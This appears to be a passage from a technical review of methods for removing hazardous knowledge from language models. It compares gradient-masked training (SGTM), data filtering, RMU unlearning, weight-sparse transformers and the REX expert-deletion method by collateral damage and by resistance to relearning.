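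| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times | Same order, but the differences are within the error |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |

Weighted gradient ascent gave the clearest result. The most entangled model was damaged most at every level of forgetting, and the six curves split into the same two groups that the entanglement measures produced.

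The fourfold difference for RMU is small in absolute terms, because RMU raised the loss on general text about a hundred times less than weight divergence regularisation did. The model with 20% SGTM steps also did about as well as the separated models, although the measures place it in the entangled group. For weight divergence regularisation, the differences on general text were within the error too. Its objective doesn't use the biology text, so the model forgets whatever the training on other text fails to protect, which may be why separating biology helped so little.

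The neighbouring subjects are the harder test because none of the methods trained on those articles, so nothing protected them directly. Separation clearly helped on these subjects only with weighted gradient ascent. Wybitul and colleagues think RMU's damage was too small for them to see any order.

### Other differences between the six models

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. They changed the training procedure, which may also have changed other properties of the models. They conclude that entanglement is one cause of collateral damage. The experiment makes that conclusion likely, but at least three other differences could explain part of the result.

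SGTM separates biology from other subjects, but it also puts biology into a small, known set of weights, which could itself make it easier to remove without damage. In LACUNA, an oracle that edited only the correct weights did much better than most methods that had to find them. The unlearning methods were not given the location of the biology weights, but they may not have needed it. Shilov and colleagues found that, in a model trained with SGTM, text on the target subject produces stronger updates in the reserved part than in the rest of the network, even without masking. Gradient ascent would therefore tend to edit the right weights automatically. To separate the effect of location from the effect of sharing, researchers would need models that store biology in equally compact places but share different amounts of structure with other subjects.

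The separated models were also trained to work without the reserved part on 10% of the other articles, so damage to that part would do them little harm, whatever their final-layer activations look like. One could call this separation, but the three measures compare only the final layer, so they don't show whether biology and other subjects share operations earlier in the network.

The models also differed in how much biology they knew before unlearning. Shilov and colleagues found that, with the settings Wybitul and colleagues used for the 100% model, the intact model learned biology so poorly that ordinary training could have reached the same biology loss with 85% less compute. Wybitul and colleagues sensibly measured each model from its own starting point, but a rise of 0.4 nats probably represents less forgetting in a model that knew less to begin with. This would make the separated models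 look better than they are.

They also trained only one model at each level and used the five seeds only for the unlearning. Since the models form two groups, the evidence is closer to a comparison of two conditions than to a smooth trend over six. It is still the best evidence available that entanglement matters, because the data and methods were the same for all six models and the effect went in the same direction for three quite different methods.

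### Deleting the reserved part

SGTM also lets the developer remove most of the model's knowledge of biology after training, by setting the reserved weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues compared this with filtering, which leaves articles out of the training data. Their weak filter removed only biology articles, and their strict filter also removed articles on neighbouring subjects.

Losses are hard to compare across subjects, so they converted them into compute. They trained four ordinary models of different sizes and fitted a curve for each group of subjects:

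loss = α · C^(−β)

Here C is the training compute, and α and β are constants. The curve shows how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach a given loss. A penalty of 38% means ordinary training could have reached the same loss with 38% less compute. A negative penalty means the model did better than ordinary training. The table gives the penalties in per cent.

| Test text | SGTM, after deletion | Weak filter | Strict filter |
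|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (to be removed) | 99 | 95 | 96 |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38 | 7 | 67 |
| General knowledge | 5 | −10 | −15 |

The penalty on general knowledge is small, at 5% in this table and 6% elsewhere in the paper. Filtering improves general knowledge because the saved compute is used to train on more general text. The 38% penalty on neighbouring subjects is much more serious, and much of it is probably collateral damage from removing shared knowledge. Even the weak filter, which kept every neighbouring article, had a 7% penalty, because some of what a model learns from biology articles also helps it understand medicine.

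SGTM resisted relearning far better than RMU. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything. The RMU model needed 50 steps, the weakly filtered model 325, and the SGTM and strictly filtered models 350 each. Yoon and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison with a model that never saw the forgotten data, and the result suggests that little usable biology remained in the SGTM model. The SGTM model was slightly worse at general knowledge, which could have slowed its relearning, so the team repeated the test with filtered models stopped early at the same general loss. SGTM then matched the weak filter, but its biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge was probably removed only superficially.

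SGTM's main advantage over filtering is that it can tolerate missing labels. Once the reserved part has specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes the reserved part, an effect known as absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured absorption on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the ability to remove. When they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled and then deleted the reserved part, the model performed only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

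The developer could also keep the intact model for trusted users, such as medical researchers. With the standard settings, that model would be poor at biology. In a looser version, biology text could also change the embeddings and some of the matrices that write to the residual stream. The penalty on biology was then 30% before deletion and 88% after it, so the intact model is more useful but the removal is less thorough.

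### Transformers with most of their weights set to zero

SGTM separates one subject that the developer chooses, while weight-sparse training is meant to make all of a model's circuits smaller, without naming any ability in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and, after every update, kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, so the model is less able to spread a concept over many entries.

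The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a target loss when every part outside it was fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same loss on its training text. Ablating a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

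Small circuits leave less room for sharing, but circuit size doesn't measure overlap, and Gao and colleagues' examples suggest that some sharing remains. Their circuit for closing strings uses two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, the other distinguishes single from double, and the head copies the type to the end of the string. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model. The circuit uses nine of them, and the other 32 may serve other behaviours. Gao and colleagues write that the model often spreads a concept over several nodes that also do other work, especially in harder tasks, although much less than a dense model does.

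Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested removal more directly. They trained dense and sparse models with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short formal proofs. Some tasks, such as proving "p and q" from separate proofs of p and q, needed a single rule. Others, such as proving "(p and q) or r", combined rules. Sheng and Fu then ablated the parts of a combined task's circuit that were not in the circuits for its single rules. In the sparse model, accuracy fell on the combined tasks but stayed largely intact on the single-rule tasks.

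This is encouraging for a developer who wants to remove a complex ability and keep the simpler skills it relies on. It doesn't show whether a developer could remove a simple skill and keep the complex ones, which would be much harder if the complex circuits contain the simple one. The tasks are also built from a few fixed proof rules, so the two kinds of circuit are easier to tell apart than they would be in ordinary language.

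Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Graphics processors multiply dense blocks of numbers quickly, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. Among models of the same total size, those with more zero weights are also less capable. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, though they hope to scale them up to the level of GPT-3, a large model from 2020.

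An approach that needs less compute is to train a small sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between them. In an early test, Gao and colleagues changed the part of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. These experiments show that a sparse model can help steer a dense one, but not that it can help remove an ability from it.

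### What carries over to large models

A 254-million-parameter model is tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues say that theirs were too small for meaningful results on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the masking idea to finished mixture-of-experts models with up to 35 billion parameters, in which a router chooses the sub-networks, or experts, for each token. The method, REX, has four main steps:

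1. Add eight new experts to each layer, copied from those that hazardous text uses more than general text does, and weaken the originals.
2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, general text updates only the old ones, and the router learns to send each kind to the right place.
3. Delete the new experts.
4. Apply a light round of RMU to what remains.

On Qwen3.5, one of the three models tested, REX lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4% (guessing gives 25%), while RMU alone lowered it to 44.1%. But REX also lowered accuracy on MMLU, the general exam, from 82.4% to 77.2%, and RMU didn't lower it at all. Across the three models, 57% to 75% of REX's loss on MMLU came from ten biology and health subjects that make up only 15% of the questions. Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Google's Gemma 4 also damaged a less related ability,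 lowering accuracy on maths word problems from 71.4% to 53.6%, although later fine-tuning reversed most of the drop.

The separation was also incomplete. In the Intern-S2 model, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU step then lowered it to 29.6%. Much of the hazardous knowledge had therefore stayed in the parts that also process general text. Separating two subjects in a finished model seems harder than keeping them apart from the start.

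Fine-tuning Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of other material raised its accuracy on the biology questions to 42.8% with REX and 78.3% with RMU. The REX figure comes from fine-tuning the model with the new experts attached, so that they could absorb any hazardous updates, and then deleting them. Outsiders who download the public model don't have those experts, so this comparison doesn't show how well that model would resist their fine-tuning.

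SGTM adds five or six per cent to the compute for a large training run, which is expensive but which a developer might accept, whereas the hundredfold increase for weight sparsity is out of the question. The harder requirement is that the developer must name the ability before training starts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) makes this less restrictive by adding several small modules to each MLP block and sending labelled data to the matching module. The developer can then switch modules on or off for different users, and one model approximates five that were trained on differently filtered data. The developer still has to choose the categories in advance, so an ability that nobody anticipated will not have a module.

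Labels also work better for subjects than for skills. A classifier can pick out biology articles, but no set of documents teaches only how to plan a cyberattack, because that skill draws on ordinary programming and reasoning. Copying an earlier word is even harder to isolate, because almost any text teaches it. HAPAX had to mask individual tokens to discourage copying, but some of the ability still returned by the end of training.

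Masking doesn't resolve what to do with knowledge that two fields need. Suppose understanding how proteins bind matters for both vaccine design and work on dangerous viruses. If the model learns this from virology articles, the knowledge goes into the reserved part, and deleting that part makes the model worse at vaccine design. If the model learns it from chemistry articles, it remains after deletion, and someone can use it to help rebuild the dangerous knowledge. Supplying the missing facts in the prompt may be enough. This attack works on models trained on filtered data, and Shilov and colleagues expect it to work on theirs.
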